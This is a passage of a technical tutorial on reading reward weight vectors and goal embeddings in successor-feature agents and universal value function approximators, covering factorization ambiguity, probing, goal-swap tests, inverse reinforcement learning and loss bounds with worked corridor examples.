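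The numbers in memory may also differ in scale. Forward-backward policies take vectors of length 1, so the policy would receive this guess as (0.67, 0.42, −0.61). The agent does not rescale the running estimate, because that estimate has to predict actual rewards.

The readout should therefore report ŵ as the agent's estimate of the task and z as the cause of its current behaviour, with separate labels. It should also give the uncertainty for each action. "Berry: 0, plausible range −1.45 to 1.45" explains the choice to go left much better than either vector does alone.

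It also helps to log z over time. Early on, z can change on every step as the agent tries different possibilities, and later its values draw closer together. Once every vector in the ellipsoid leads to the same action, the difference between z and ŵ no longer affects what the agent does. An agent that forgets may never reach that point, because its ellipsoid stops shrinking when old evidence fades as fast as new evidence arrives. Some of its behaviour will then always be exploration.

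### An agent that learns only w

Most successor-feature agents keep adjusting both ψ and w, which makes it hard to tell why their behaviour has changed. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* removes this difficulty by calculating ψ once, for an agent that moves at random, and never relearning it. The agent takes the action with the highest ψ·w. In the version that starts with a map of the environment, the agent learns only w, so changes in its behaviour come only from w and random exploration.

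The test maze had 84 cells, and the goal alternated between two places, staying in each for 250,000 steps. At each change, the agent kept its old w and corrected it a little after every transition. Its return dropped only briefly before returning to nearly the maximum. Two agents that learned their features or values with a neural network lost most of their return at each change.

The comparison favours the spectral agent because it had a complete description of the maze before it started. A second version built its map from its own moves and did about as well, but it observed which cell it was in, while the other two agents worked from images. The rival successor-feature agent also updated w only once every 16 steps, with a learning rate 300 times smaller, so part of its lag may come from those settings.

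The 128 features are patterns spread over the whole maze, so moving the goal by a few cells can change many weights at once. Plotting φ·w for every cell and action is more informative than reading the weights directly, because the goal shows up as a peak. The version that builds its own map recalculates the patterns every 1,000 steps but keeps the current w, so a saved w can only be interpreted with the features from the same point in training.

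Even a correct w can mislead a reader about what this agent will do. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* describes a mouse that can reach cheese only through a narrow corridor lined with lava. The mouse's fixed predictions assume that it moves at random, in which case it would probably step into the lava, so the predicted value of entering the corridor is negative. The mouse stays out and never gets the cheese, although it could walk straight through if it were careful. The error is in the predictions, and w can still be right about the rewards for cheese and lava.

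### Weights that follow completed subgoals

Weights can also change by rule, without estimation. *VADAR* (Saxena, Goel and colleagues, 2026) trains robots on long tasks with several subgoals. The agent learns a separate value for each subgoal, and a rule sets the weights on these values according to which subgoals the robot has completed. If we treat each subgoal's reward as a feature, the weighted sum corresponds only approximately to ψ·w, because the training caps the values.

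Suppose the agent has to pick up a berry, then a coin, and then go home. The four rules that the researchers considered give these weights:

| Rule | At the start | After the berry | After the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current subgoal only | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Current and later subgoals | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Next subgoal only | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
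| Next and later subgoals | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

The last rule is the default. Under it, the berry has a weight of 0 exactly when the agent should be picking it up. The agent still learns to pick it up because it can't complete the coin subgoal without it, so the 0 doesn't indicate indifference. After the agent picks up the berry, the weight is still 0, but now because that subgoal is finished.

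The weighted sum is also computed as if the current weights were permanent, but they will change when the agent completes its next subgoal, so the sum is not the return under the weights the agent will actually have over time. It still worked well as a training signal. On a simulated dishwasher-loading task, only the agents whose weights included later subgoals learned to succeed reliably. Agents that weighted only the current subgoal did no better than the baselines.

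These weights normally exist only during training. The finished policy takes in the state and outputs an action without using subgoals or a weight vector, so the deployed robot has no weights to read. Saxena and colleagues describe one exception, a test in which a fixed policy generated four candidate action sequences and the weighted values determined which one was chosen. Success rose from 23% to 55% on a tea-arranging task and from 32% to 77% on a tool-hanging task. In that set-up, a reader can log the weights as the robot works. The weights change as soon as the program registers a subgoal as complete, so the reader needs to check whether it registers completion correctly.

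## Reading goal embeddings in universal value function approximators

Many agents that pursue changing goals have no reward weight vector w. In a universal value function approximator (UVFA), the network turns the goal it receives into a vector called the goal embedding. The entries of this embedding are not reward weights, even though some UVFAs compute the value as the dot product of the embedding and another vector, just as a successor-feature agent does with w and ψ. Reading the embedding therefore requires other methods.

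### Two architectures

Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) described two designs in *Universal Value Function Approximators*. The concatenated design joins the state and the goal into one input for a single network. The first layer multiplies the goal by learned weights and adds the product to what it computes from the state. This product is the closest thing to a goal embedding in this design, because every later number also depends on the state.

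The two-stream design has one network that turns the state into a vector u and another that turns the goal into a vector e of the same length. A simple function, usually the dot product, combines them:

V(s, g) = u(s)·e(g)

V(s, g) is the value of state s if the agent acts optimally for goal g. For action values, the state embedding u also depends on the action. Schaul and colleagues write φ for the state embedding and ψ for the goal embedding, which can confuse anyone used to successor features, because their ψ takes the place of the reward weight vector w.

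They trained the two-stream design in stages:

1. Put the known values in a table with one row per state and one column per goal.
2. Factorize the table, which means finding a short vector for each row and each column so that their dot products approximately reproduce the values. This step ignores what the states and goals look like.
3. Train one network to predict the row vectors from the states and another to predict the column vectors from the goals.
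4. Optionally, train both networks together a little longer.

After step 3, the goal network can embed a goal that had no column in the table. In a small grid with two rooms, training in stages was about ten times faster than training the whole network directly on the values.

### The 2015 experiments

Most of the tests used small grids in which the goal was to reach a particular cell. Schaul and colleagues scored the resulting policies on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is optimal. The scores declined only gradually as they hid more of the table. A UVFA trained with a random half of the cells as goals also gave useful values for goals in the other half.

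Goals in an area with no training goals were harder. In a four-room grid, a UVFA trained on goals in three rooms scored 24% (± 8%) on goals in the fourth, although its training included states from that room.

In these tests the researchers supplied the correct values. To have the UVFA learn from experience instead, they first trained a separate value function for each of a few goals and filled the table with those estimates. They tried this in the video game Ms Pacman, where each goal was to eat one particular pellet. A UVFA trained on 29 pellets produced value maps for five other pellets that resembled the maps learned separately for those five. The paper gives only preliminary evidence, without numbers, of how well an agent would play using these values.

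Training a UVFA directly on rewards tended to be unstable. Replacing the dot product with γ raised to the distance between u and e worked better, and it also makes the embeddings easier to read.

### Relabelled goals and hierarchies

An agent that is rewarded only for reaching its goal may never get a reward. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) addressed this by relabelling failures. After each episode, the program stores the transitions a second time with a goal that the agent did reach, such as the final state, and recalculates the rewards. In one test, the agent had to turn one string of bits into another by flipping one bit at a time. With relabelling, it could solve this for strings of up to 50 bits, compared with 13 without. The method also made it possible to train a robot arm to push, slide and lift objects using only a success-or-failure signal.

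Relabelling fills the agent's memory with goals that it was not pursuing at the time, so someone who wants to know its goal should log the input while it acts. Even that input can be misread. The numbers given to the robot arm's policy change as the arm moves, even though the target stays still, because they describe the target's position relative to the gripper.

*Hierarchical Universal Value Function Approximators* (Arora, 2024) extended the two-stream design to agents that choose among options, which are reusable behaviours such as heading for a certain room. The agent uses one value function to pick the option and another to pick the actions within it. Each value function has its own goal embedding, so researchers have to specify which level they are reading. The tables have three or four dimensions (states, goals, options and actions), and Arora factorized them with PARAFAC, using 50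 numbers per embedding.

With 25 goals in the four-room grid, the hierarchical agent reached its training goals about as quickly as one using the original table. It also reached goals in the unseen fourth room. An ordinary UVFA, which had to fit the state, option and action into a single embedding, took longer and varied more. In Ms Pacman, training on 30 pellets was enough to approximate the values for pellets outside the training set.

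### A corridor with two goals

Suppose a corridor has three cells, with a berry in the left cell and a coin in the right cell. The agent's goal is either the berry or the coin. Picking up the goal object gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9. For the berry goal, the value is 1 in the left cell, where the agent can pick up the berry immediately, 0.9 in the middle cell, and 0.81 in the right cell. For the coin goal, the values are reversed.

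We can factorize this table by making the first entry of each state embedding the average of the state's two values and the second entry half their difference (berry minus coin). The left cell's embedding is (0.905, 0.095). The goal embeddings are (1, 1) for the berry and (1, −1) for the coin. For example, the left cell's value for the coin goal is 0.905 − 0.095 = 0.81.

Any invertible matrix M gives another factorization. If e becomes Me and u becomes (Mᵀ)⁻¹u, the matrices cancel in the dot product and every value stays the same. With M = [0.5, 0.5; 0.5, −0.5], the embeddings change from version A to version B in the table below. Version C comes from a different matrix.

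| Vector | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berry goal | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Coin goal | (1, −1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Left cell | (0.905, 0.095) | (1, 0.81) | (1, −0.19) |
| Middle cell | (0.9, 0) | (0.9, 0.9) | (0.9, 0) |
| Right cell | (0.905, −0.095) | (0.81, 1) | (0.81, 0.19) |

The agent behaves identically in all three versions. But someone who read the coin goal's embedding as reward weights would conclude that the second entry is a penalty in version A, only the second entry matters in B, and both entries are rewarded equally in C.

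Mixing the features of a successor-feature agent changes w in the same way, but a reader can still multiply φ by w to get the reward for an event. A reader can't do this with a UVFA, which has no φ. PARAFAC leaves less freedom to mix the entries, because factorizations of tables with three or more dimensions are often unique except for their order and scale. Arora's embeddings may therefore be less arbitrary than those in the corridor, but their entries still weight patterns of value, not rewards.

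### Why version B is not a reward weight vector

In version B, the goal embeddings look exactly like reward weights: (1, 0) for the berry and (0, 1) for the coin. To check whether they are, we can treat u as successor features and work out what the features of a single step would have to be. By the Bellman equation, they are u(s) − 0.9u(s′). For a step from the middle to the left, this gives

(0.9, 0.9) − 0.9 × (1, 0.81) = (0, 0.171)

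With the berry goal's embedding, the reward for this step is 0, which is correct. With the coin goal's embedding, it is 0.171 when the actual reward is 0, so the agent would seem to get a reward for walking away from the coin.

The calculation fails because the first entry of u is the value of heading for the berry and the second is the value of heading for the coin, while successor features describe what follows under a single policy. Park, Mann and Levine (2025) make this point in *Dual Goal Representations*, where they say that optimal values for reaching goals "do not correspond to any successor features" of a fixed policy. *State2vec* (2019) traces the difficulty to using the task vector as both w and z, which Borsa and colleagues kept separate.

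Reward weights and goal embeddings behave differently when added. If the agent may collect both objects, a successor-feature agent can use w = (1, 1). From the middle, the policy of fetching the berry and then the coin has successor features of 0.9 and 0.656, so its value is 1.556, which is correct. Adding the two goal embeddings gives a value of 1.8. No policy can achieve that, because the agent would have to walk left and right at the same time.

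The value table also depends on the discount factor and the layout. With γ = 0.5, the middle cell has a value of 0.5 for either goal instead of 0.9, although the rewards are the same. A wall between the left and middle cells would reduce the berry goal's value in the middle to 0. These changes belong in ψ in a successor-feature agent, but they can appear in u, e or both in a UVFA.

Some dot products are even harder to interpret. *Bilinear value networks* (Hong, Yang and Agrawal, 2022) lets the goal half depend on the current state too. This improved transfer to new goals, but the vector for a goal changes as the agent moves, so there is no single embedding to read. In their review, Carvalho and colleagues describe agents that learn a dot product by distinguishing states they will reach from random ones. The half used for prediction resembles ψ but isn't necessarily a discounted sum.

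### Comparing goals

Individual entries may be meaningless even when the arrangement of the embeddings is informative. Schaul and colleagues' two-dimensional map of the goal embeddings for a one-room grid showed the grid's loop and dead ends. When they factorized the four-room table with three numbers per embedding, one number seemed to separate the corners from the inside of the rooms and the other two together to identify the room. These are visual impressions, and the paper doesn't measure how reliable they are.

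Distances between embeddings also depend on the factorization. The cosine similarity of the berry and coin embeddings is 0 in versions A and B but 0.71 in version C. Comparing the goals' columns in the value table avoids this problem, since their cosine similarity is 0.985 in every version. The similarity is high because both goals have high values everywhere in such a short corridor.

That similarity also shows how easily a compressed embedding can lose the difference between goals. If we keep only the first entry in version A, the factorization still accounts for 99.3% of the sum of squared values, but both goals now have the embedding (1), which doesn't indicate which way an agent in the middle should go. Schaul and colleagues found a more favourable pattern in the four-room grid, where policies were already near their best with few dimensions, although adding more still reduced the value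 errors. A reader should therefore check policies as well as value errors.

Park and colleagues propose describing a goal by the number of steps to it from every state, so each entry has a fixed meaning. In the corridor, with the cells listed from left to right, the berry goal is (0, 1, 2) and the coin goal is (2, 1, 0). They prove that this description contains enough information to act optimally and is unaffected by noise in how the goal looks.

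Anyone can produce such a list from a UVFA of any architecture by choosing a few recognizable states and computing the goal's value from each. If the environment is deterministic and the reward is 1 on reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, the number of steps to the goal is the base-γ logarithm of the value. For example, a value of 0.81 with γ = 0.9 means two steps. In the distance-based version that Schaul and colleagues trained on rewards, the distance between u and e is already this number.

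For larger problems, Park and colleagues approximate the list of step counts with the goal vector from a learned dot product and pass that vector to a separate policy network. This improved performance across 20 simulated tasks. The vector's entries are again arbitrary, so a reader should use the step counts instead.

### What probes can establish

A probe is a small model, often linear, trained to predict a property from a network's internal numbers. If a probe can predict the goal from an embedding, the embedding contains that information, but this is weak evidence about what the agent does with it. When embeddings have more dimensions than there are goals, a linear probe can usually identify every goal even if the embeddings are random.

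Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, tested how much of an embedding's content agents use. They trained agents to steer a simulated four-legged robot through a large maze, varying only how each goal was represented. One agent received a list of the goal's exact distances from 256 landmarks, another the learned approximation from Park and colleagues, and a third a fixed random code for each goal cell. Their success rates were 30.0%, 32.2% and 31.9%, respectively.

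The random code contained no information about distances, so these agents apparently used little more than the goal's identity. An agent that received the raw goal did worse, with 15.7% success, which suggests that a distinctive code for each goal helps regardless of the code's geometry. Giving the agent a random code for its own position helped much more, raising success by about 40 percentage points.

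The experiment shows that a reader can find an accurate map of the maze in a goal representation even when the agent would do just as well without it. However, these agents used concatenated inputs, whereas a two-stream UVFA that multiplies e by u necessarily uses more than the goal's identity. The benefit of better position codes also did not carry over from maze navigation to manipulation tasks.

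*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) distinguishes three levels of evidence for robot policies that take images and instructions:

- Weak decodability means that a probe works on data like its training data. It might only have learned that the target is always the red mug.
- Strong decodability means that the same probe still works, without retraining, when someone changes the input, for example by choosing another target.
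- Steerability means that shifting the internal numbers in the probe's direction changes the robot's actions accordingly.

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) used linear probes to recover an agent's current subgoal from a sequence model trained only on behaviour, without subgoal labels. In robotics, *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) found that success rates tended to be higher for instructions whose targets a probe could identify more accurately. This correlation doesn't show that the robot used the information the probe found.

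### Swapping one goal for another

One can test whether an embedding controls behaviour by overwriting it with another goal's embedding, just as one can overwrite w. If the agent is in the middle of the corridor and heading for the berry, replacing (1, 1) with (1, −1) in version A should make it turn right. The result is the same in every version, provided that both embeddings come from that version.

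Swapping the whole vector is important. Changing only the second entry to the coin goal's value happens to work in version A, but in version B it gives (1, 1), the sum of the two goals, so the agent in the middle has no reason to prefer either side.

In a two-stream UVFA that chooses actions by u·e, the goal affects behaviour only through e, so completely swapping e for another goal's embedding has to switch the agent's behaviour to that goal. If it doesn't, some other part of the agent is choosing the actions. For example, Park and colleagues' agents choose actions with a separate policy network, so the swap has to change that network's input.

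The clearest published test of this kind used robots that follow written instructions rather than UVFAs. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept the scene fixed and changed the instruction to name a different object that the robot could see and reach. In simulation, four robot policies still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, and for the newly named one in 0.5% to 13.0%. Two of the policies behaved similarly on real robots. Yet linear probes on those two policies identified the newly named object with essentially perfect accuracy.

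The robots used the instruction on one group of tasks, where replacing it with a random sentence reduced success from about 98% to between 4% and 12%. On the tasks with the swapped objects, the scene had always appeared with the same target during training, so the policies could succeed without using the name. Anyone relying on the probe alone would have reported the wrong goal in most trials.

No published study seems to have both probed and swapped the goal embedding of a UVFA. Schaul and colleagues tested values and policies for new goals, and Sakib and colleagues trained a new agent for each type of code instead of swapping codes in a trained one. We therefore do not know how often a UVFA that receives its goal as a concatenated input would follow the scene instead of the goal, as these robots did.

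### Telling the designs apart in people

Even if we can't look inside an agent, we may be able to tell which design it uses from its choices on new tasks. A UVFA estimates values for a new task from the pattern of values across old tasks, whereas a successor-feature agent with GPI reuses its old policies.

Tomov, Schulz and Gershman compared these predictions with human behaviour in a 2019 preprint, later published as *Multi-task reinforcement learning in humans*. Participants made two choices in a row to collect several features whose rewards changed between tasks. The researchers compared participants' behaviour with that of both designs, as well as a model-based planner and an ordinary value learner. Participants who had learned the task mostly reused old policies, as successor features with GPI predict.

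In *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*, Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues (2025) followed this up with a brain-scanning study of 38 people. Participants saw the prices of three kinds of gem, which served as the reward weights, and chose one of four cities with different numbers of each gem. In training, cities 1 and 4 were always the best choices. Under the new test prices, cities 2 and 3 were best, but participants still chose city 1 or 4 in 68.8% of trials, and picked the better of the two in 92.9% of those trials. A planner with full knowledge would have switched to city 2 or 3, and someone choosing out of habit would not have picked the better of cities 1 and 4 so reliably.

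This result is weaker evidence against a UVFA. The third gem had a price of 0 in every training task, so a simple UVFA whose values are linear in the prices would learn nothing about that gem and ignore it in the test. Given the published prices and gem counts, such a UVFA would make the same choice as GPI in three of the four test tasks. In the fourth, it would pick city 3, while GPI picks city 4.

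If the test tasks were equally common, GPI predicts that people choose city 4 half the time, and this UVFA predicts a quarter. People chose it 26.3% of the time, which fits the UVFA better. But the UVFA also predicts that nobody chooses city 2, and people chose it 15.2% of the time. Neither model fits the totals without added noise or planning.

*Preemptive Solving of Future Problems* (Carvalho, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different explanation, called Multitask Preplay. While replaying one task, the agent also imagines pursuing other goals it could have reached, and learns from this imagined practice. In grid-world experiments with 100 people each, participants learned routes to some objects and then had to fetch others they had passed.

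In one experiment, a shortcut opened before the test. The old route took 61 steps and the shortcut 55, but people partly reused an old route 62.8% of the time.

| Model | Success on the new goal | Reuse of an old route |
|---|---|---|
| UVFA | 0% | |
| Successor features for landmarks | 7.65% | |
| Hindsight experience replay | 5.56% | |
| Depth-first search | similar to people | 39.0% |
| Multitask Preplay | 97.7% | 99.5% |

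Carvalho and colleagues conclude that Multitask Preplay matches people best, although the human reuse rate is closer to that of depth-first search, a planning method. Response times are better evidence for preplay. In another experiment, people started faster from a place on a familiar route than from an unfamiliar place, even though the familiar place was 56 steps from the goal and the unfamiliar one was only 44 steps away. Someone planning from scratch should have taken longer to start on the longer route.

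A version in a two-dimensional Minecraft-like world gave similar results. People reused old routes about 67% of the time, whether or not they had known the test goal in advance. The UVFA and the successor-feature model never reached the new goals, while Multitask Preplay succeeded 97.5% of the time.

These failures don't rule out either design as an account of how people store what they learn. The plain UVFA and the successor-feature model failed because they had no experience of the last part of the route. Multitask Preplay also trains a value network that takes the goal as an input, so it is a UVFA with additional imagined practice. Carvalho and colleagues note that the same practice could train other predictive representations.

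## Checking the vector against the agent's behaviour

The last step of a readout checks whether the agent takes the action with the highest ψ·w. A single match shows little, because an agent that turns right at every fork would also choose the coin over the thorny bush if the coin were on the right. For a stricter test, a tester can change one weight and see whether the behaviour changes as ψ·w predicts, predict the agent's choices in new situations, or infer weights from its choices alone and compare them with the stored ones.

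### Changing one weight

The tester changes one weight, recalculates ψ·w, writes down the predicted action and then lets the agent act. At the fork, setting the scratch weight to 0 should send the agent left.

| Change to w = (1, 1, −1) | Value of left | Value of right | Predicted action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.81 | Right |
| Scratch weight to 0 | 1 | 0.81 | Left |
| Scratch weight to −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.81 | Right |
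| Berry weight to 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.81 | Right |
| Coin weight to −1 | 0 | −0.81 | Left |

Changes that should not affect the agent's behaviour, such as setting the scratch weight to −0.3, are also useful tests. An agent that behaves erratically after any interference might turn left when the weight is 0, but it would probably also turn left when the weight is −0.3.

Raising the scratch weight in small steps gives a more precise test. The agent should switch to the left once the weight passes −0.19. If it switches at −0.4 instead, it must be valuing the path to the coin at 0.6, so its prediction for the coin is too low.

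Learning has to be off during the test. Suppose the tester sets the scratch weight to 0 and the agent still updates w with a step size of 0.1. The agent goes left and gets a berry and a scratch. The reward is 0, but φ·w is 1, so the update changes the weights to (0.9, 1, −0.1). Going left is now worth 0.8, and on the next visit the agent goes right again. After ten visits, the tester might conclude that the scratch weight hardly matters.

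In agents that use one vector as both w and z, changing a weight also changes ψ. The tester can either change the vector only where it multiplies ψ, or recalculate ψ with the new vector before making the prediction.

*PsiPhi-Learning* (Filos, Lyle and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment close to this test. The agent had learned to collect coloured coins in a grid and then faced four new tasks with different combinations of rewards and penalties for red and green coins. At first its average returns were 1.0, 0.2, 0.2 and −0.4. After one episode, it re-estimated w by least squares and reached the maximum return of 1.0 on all four. An imitation-learning agent needed 100 episodes to do the same. The new w redirected the behaviour, but the whole vector changed at once, so the result doesn't show what each entry does.

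### Predicting choices in new situations

In the second test, the tester leaves the agent unchanged and uses w to predict what it will do in a new situation, preferably one where rival vectors give different predictions. For example, (1, 1, −1) and the ridge estimate (0, 0.91, 0) both predict that the agent goes right at the original fork, so more visits there would not distinguish them. At the fork with a clean berry on the left, the first vector predicts left and the second predicts right.

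The predictions also need a baseline. If the agent goes straight on in 80% of situations, anyone can predict 80% of its actions without knowing its weights.

Filos and colleagues compared a model that infers reward weights with a baseline that has none, using a driving simulation with a roundabout. They recorded the actions of other drivers, kept 20% of the recordings for testing, and trained both models on the rest. The baseline, behaviour cloning, learns which action follows which situation. It predicted just over 80% of the held-out actions. The second model, which inferred a w and a ψ for each driver, did about equally well. Its accuracy rose to about 95% only when it also learned from its own driving on a series of tasks, which improved the features it shared with its models of the other drivers.

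The gain in this experiment therefore came from better features, and having a weight vector didn't improve the predictions by itself. A tester who predicts 80% of an agent's choices correctly with w should check how well a model without w predicts them before attributing any of that accuracy to the vector.

### What choices show about the weights

The third test starts from behaviour alone. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s when it could have taken b.

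1. If the agent always takes the action with the highest value, then Q(s, a) ≥ Q(s, b).
2. Both values are dot products, so ψ(s, a)·w ≥ ψ(s, b)·w.
3. Subtracting gives (ψ(s, a) − ψ(s, b))·w ≥ 0.

Each choice the agent makes rules out every weight vector on one side of a plane through the origin. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves this for a whole policy, a result that goes back to Ng and Russell (2000). The vectors consistent with all the observed choices are the behaviour-implied weights.

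When the agent chooses the coin over the bush at the original fork, this shows only that 0.81 times the coin weight is at least the sum of the berry and scratch weights. The true vector (1, 1, −1) satisfies this, but so do (0, 1, 0), (−5, 1, 5) and (−1, −1, −1), the last of which would make the agent prefer to avoid all three.

A second choice can reveal much more. If the agent also takes a clean berry over the coin, the berry weight is at least 0.81 times the coin weight. Combining the two choices gives

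berry ≥ 0.81 × coin ≥ berry + scratch,

so the scratch weight can't be positive. Neither choice shows this on its own.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures the remaining ambiguity by the volume of weight vectors consistent with the agent's choices, counting only vectors of length 1 or less. In the example, the first choice leaves 50% of the volume and the second leaves 10.5%. If the agent also prefers the coin to an empty path, the coin weight can't be negative and 4% remains. That 4% still includes scaled-down versions of both (1, 1, −1) and (1, 0.1, −5), so the choices determine the sign of each weight but not its size.

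Larian and colleagues show that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward weights ambiguous, and that another environment can remove some of the ambiguity. For example, if every berry grows on a thorny bush, no choice in that environment can separate the berry weight from the scratch weight. Their method therefore selects informative environments first, then what to ask in each.

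They also compared kinds of feedback. With five queries, demonstrations narrowed down the weights most, because each demonstrated action counts as better than every alternative. With unlimited queries, comparisons between pairs of trajectories did best, because they can cover behaviour that a good agent would never show. A tester who can build new forks gets some of the same benefit, because each fork makes the agent compare two outcomes the tester chose.

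The tester compares the stored w with this evidence by checking whether it satisfies every inequality. Measuring its distance from one inferred vector is less useful, because many other vectors may explain the choices equally well. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no choice, so the tester cannot infer the scale of w from choices like these.

A vector of zeros satisfies every inequality because it makes all actions equally good, so the tester should also require the chosen action to be strictly better wherever the agent has a consistent preference. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) covers the related problem of checking whether a robot's reward weights agree with a person's. There too, it isn't enough for the robot's weights to make the person's best policy optimal.

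Under GPI, the agent takes the action with the highest value under any of its stored policies, and an observer can't see which policy produced that value. The vectors consistent with the observed actions therefore form several separate regions, one for each policy that could have produced it. Logging that policy at each step removes this problem.

### Inferring weights with successor features

Real agents don't always take the best action, so researchers usually assume only that better actions are more probable. Filos and colleagues make the probability of an action proportional to exp(ψ·w). With w = (1, 1, −1), the agent at the fork goes right 69% of the time. With w = (5, 5, −5), it goes right 98% of the time. The direction of an inferred w describes the agent's goal, and its length describes how consistently the agent pursues that goal, so a long vector isn't evidence of large rewards.

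Their method, inverse temporal difference learning, needs no rewards and no hand-written features. It alternates between two steps:

1. Adjust each demonstrator's ψ and w to make its observed actions more probable.
2. Adjust the shared features φ, along with ψ, so that φ matches ψ(s, a) − γψ(s′, a′). This is the Bellman equation for successor features solved for φ.

The inferred reward is φ·w. To test it, the researchers trained new agents on the inferred rewards and scored them on the true ones. A score of 1 equals the return of an agent trained on the true rewards. The scores were 0.92 at the roundabout, 0.77 in the coin grid and 0.35 in FruitBot, a game played from images. GAIL, an older method that also infers rewards, scored 0.77, 0.73 and 0.31. Each result is an average of three runs, and the difference in FruitBot is within the margin of error. The first three learned features in the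 coin grid responded mainly to red, green and yellow coins, so a reader could have named them.

Even a perfect result from this method would leave the reward partly undetermined. Filos and colleagues prove that the method recovers rewards only up to potential shaping, which adds γP(s′) − P(s) to every reward, for some function P of the state, without changing which policy is best.

For example, let P be 1 in the state just before the agent picks up the coin, and 0 everywhere else. The step into that state now gives a reward of 0.9, and picking up the coin gives 1 − 1 = 0. Going right at the fork is still worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Waiting next to the coin gives a reward of −0.1 per step, so the agent still picks it up. An observer can't tell whether the agent gets its reward for the coin or for arriving beside it.

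The three named features of the running example can't express this shaped reward, because none of them records arriving beside a coin. Fixing the features in advance therefore removes some of the ambiguity. The BASIS method in *Basis for Intentions* (Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine, 2022) does this with features learned from earlier tasks. It first trains an agent with rewards on several tasks, which gives it φ, ψ and a w for each task. Given demonstrations of a new task, it keeps φ fixed, starts from the average of those w's, and adjusts w and ψ to make the demonstrated actions probable.

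In one test, the agent had learned to pick one kind of fruit per task. It then saw a demonstrator whose preference was 80% for red fruit, 20% for orange and none for green. Abdulhai and colleagues compared BASIS with three other methods over ten random seeds. After 10,000 demonstrations, BASIS's return was 15 below the demonstrator's 40, the smallest gap of the four. It needed less than a third of the demonstrations to pass the other methods' best final result. It also predicted the reward more accurately after 100 demonstrations than the others did after 1,000.

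On a simulated highway, the demonstrator preferred the left lane. The BASIS agent kept to that lane 80% of the time, compared with 60% for the best alternative. Pre-training helped most on the harder roundabout task, where a version without it did poorly. But BASIS depends on someone choosing earlier tasks that are relevant to the new one.

Abdulhai and colleagues measured returns and reward errors separately because an agent with inaccurate rewards can still act correctly if it ranks the actions correctly. Both studies compared inferred rewards with true ones, but did not compare an inferred w with a vector stored inside the demonstrator. They show that the third test is feasible, but not how closely the two vectors would agree.

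### What a reading error can cost

Suppose a reader obtains ŵ when the correct vector is w, and someone then uses the best policy for ŵ. The loss has an upper limit:

1. On any transition, φ·w and φ·ŵ differ by at most φ_max‖w − ŵ‖, where φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector.
2. Over the whole discounted future, the value of any policy differs by at most φ_max‖w − ŵ‖/(1 − γ).
3. The policy that is best for w can look worse than it is by this much, and the policy that is best for ŵ can look better than it is by this much. The total loss is therefore at most 2φ_max‖w − ŵ‖/(1 − γ).

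This is the distance term in the bound that Barreto and colleagues proved for GPI agents. The full bound also has an error term, ε:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × min‖w − w_j‖ + ε)

Here the w_j are the tasks for which the agent already has optimal policies, and ε is the largest error in its estimates of those policies' values on the current task. Errors in ψ and in w both count towards ε.

Filos and colleagues give a version of the bound that separates these errors. An error in ψ adds to the bound in proportion to the length of w, while an error in the predicted reward is counted several times because it can recur at every step. With γ = 0.9 and w = (1, 1, −1), an error of 0.1 in ψ adds about 3.5 to the bound, and an error of 0.1 in each predicted reward adds 24.

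The bound is loose but has practical uses. Barreto and colleagues suggest that an agent with limited memory could store a new policy only when the new w is far enough from those it already has. Carvalho and colleagues' Keyboard agent builds its query from known training vectors because GPI might perform poorly on a query far from all of them.

For a single decision, a reader can calculate exactly how large an error in w must be before it can change the predicted choice. At the original fork, going right is better by 0.81, and the difference between the two actions' successor features is (1, −0.81, 1), which has length 1.63. Any error in w shorter than 0.81/1.63, or about 0.50, leaves the prediction unchanged.

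The direction of the error matters as much as its length. Reading (0, 1, 0) instead of (1, 1, −1) is an error of length 1.41, but it changes neither action's value at the original fork. At the fork with the clean berry, an agent using the misread vector would take the coin and lose 0.19 in value. If the true scratch weight is −0.2, reading it as −0.18 reverses the predicted choice, but the predicted action is worth only 0.01 less than the best one. A wrong prediction is weak evidence against a vector at a near tie like this, but strong evidence when one action is much better than the other.

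### A vector that steers better than least squares

So far, the best vector has meant the one that describes the reward most accurately. In a behaviour foundation model, the vector usually also selects the policy, and the most accurate vector may not select the best policy. Tu and colleagues studied this problem in October 2026, starting with their own bound.

For a given policy, the successor measure M is the discounted number of future visits to each state. Let r be the true reward and r̂ the reward that the task vector reproduces, with Δr = r̂ − r. Let ΔM be the visits of the best policy for r̂ minus the visits of the best policy for r. The proof takes four steps:

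1. A policy's value is the sum of its visits times the rewards, so the loss from using the policy for r̂ is −ΔM·r.
2. Since r = r̂ − Δr, the loss equals ΔM·Δr − ΔM·r̂.
3. The first policy is the best one for r̂, so ΔM·r̂ can't be negative. The loss is therefore at most ΔM·Δr.
4. This is at most ‖ΔM‖₁‖Δr‖∞, the total difference in visits times the largest reward error.

The bound is zero if either the rewards or the visits are right. With the vector (0, 1, 0), the agent has the wrong rewards for berries and scratches but still goes to the coin at the original fork. Its visits are the same, so this bound correctly gives a loss of zero there. The bound based on the distance between the vectors gives 40.

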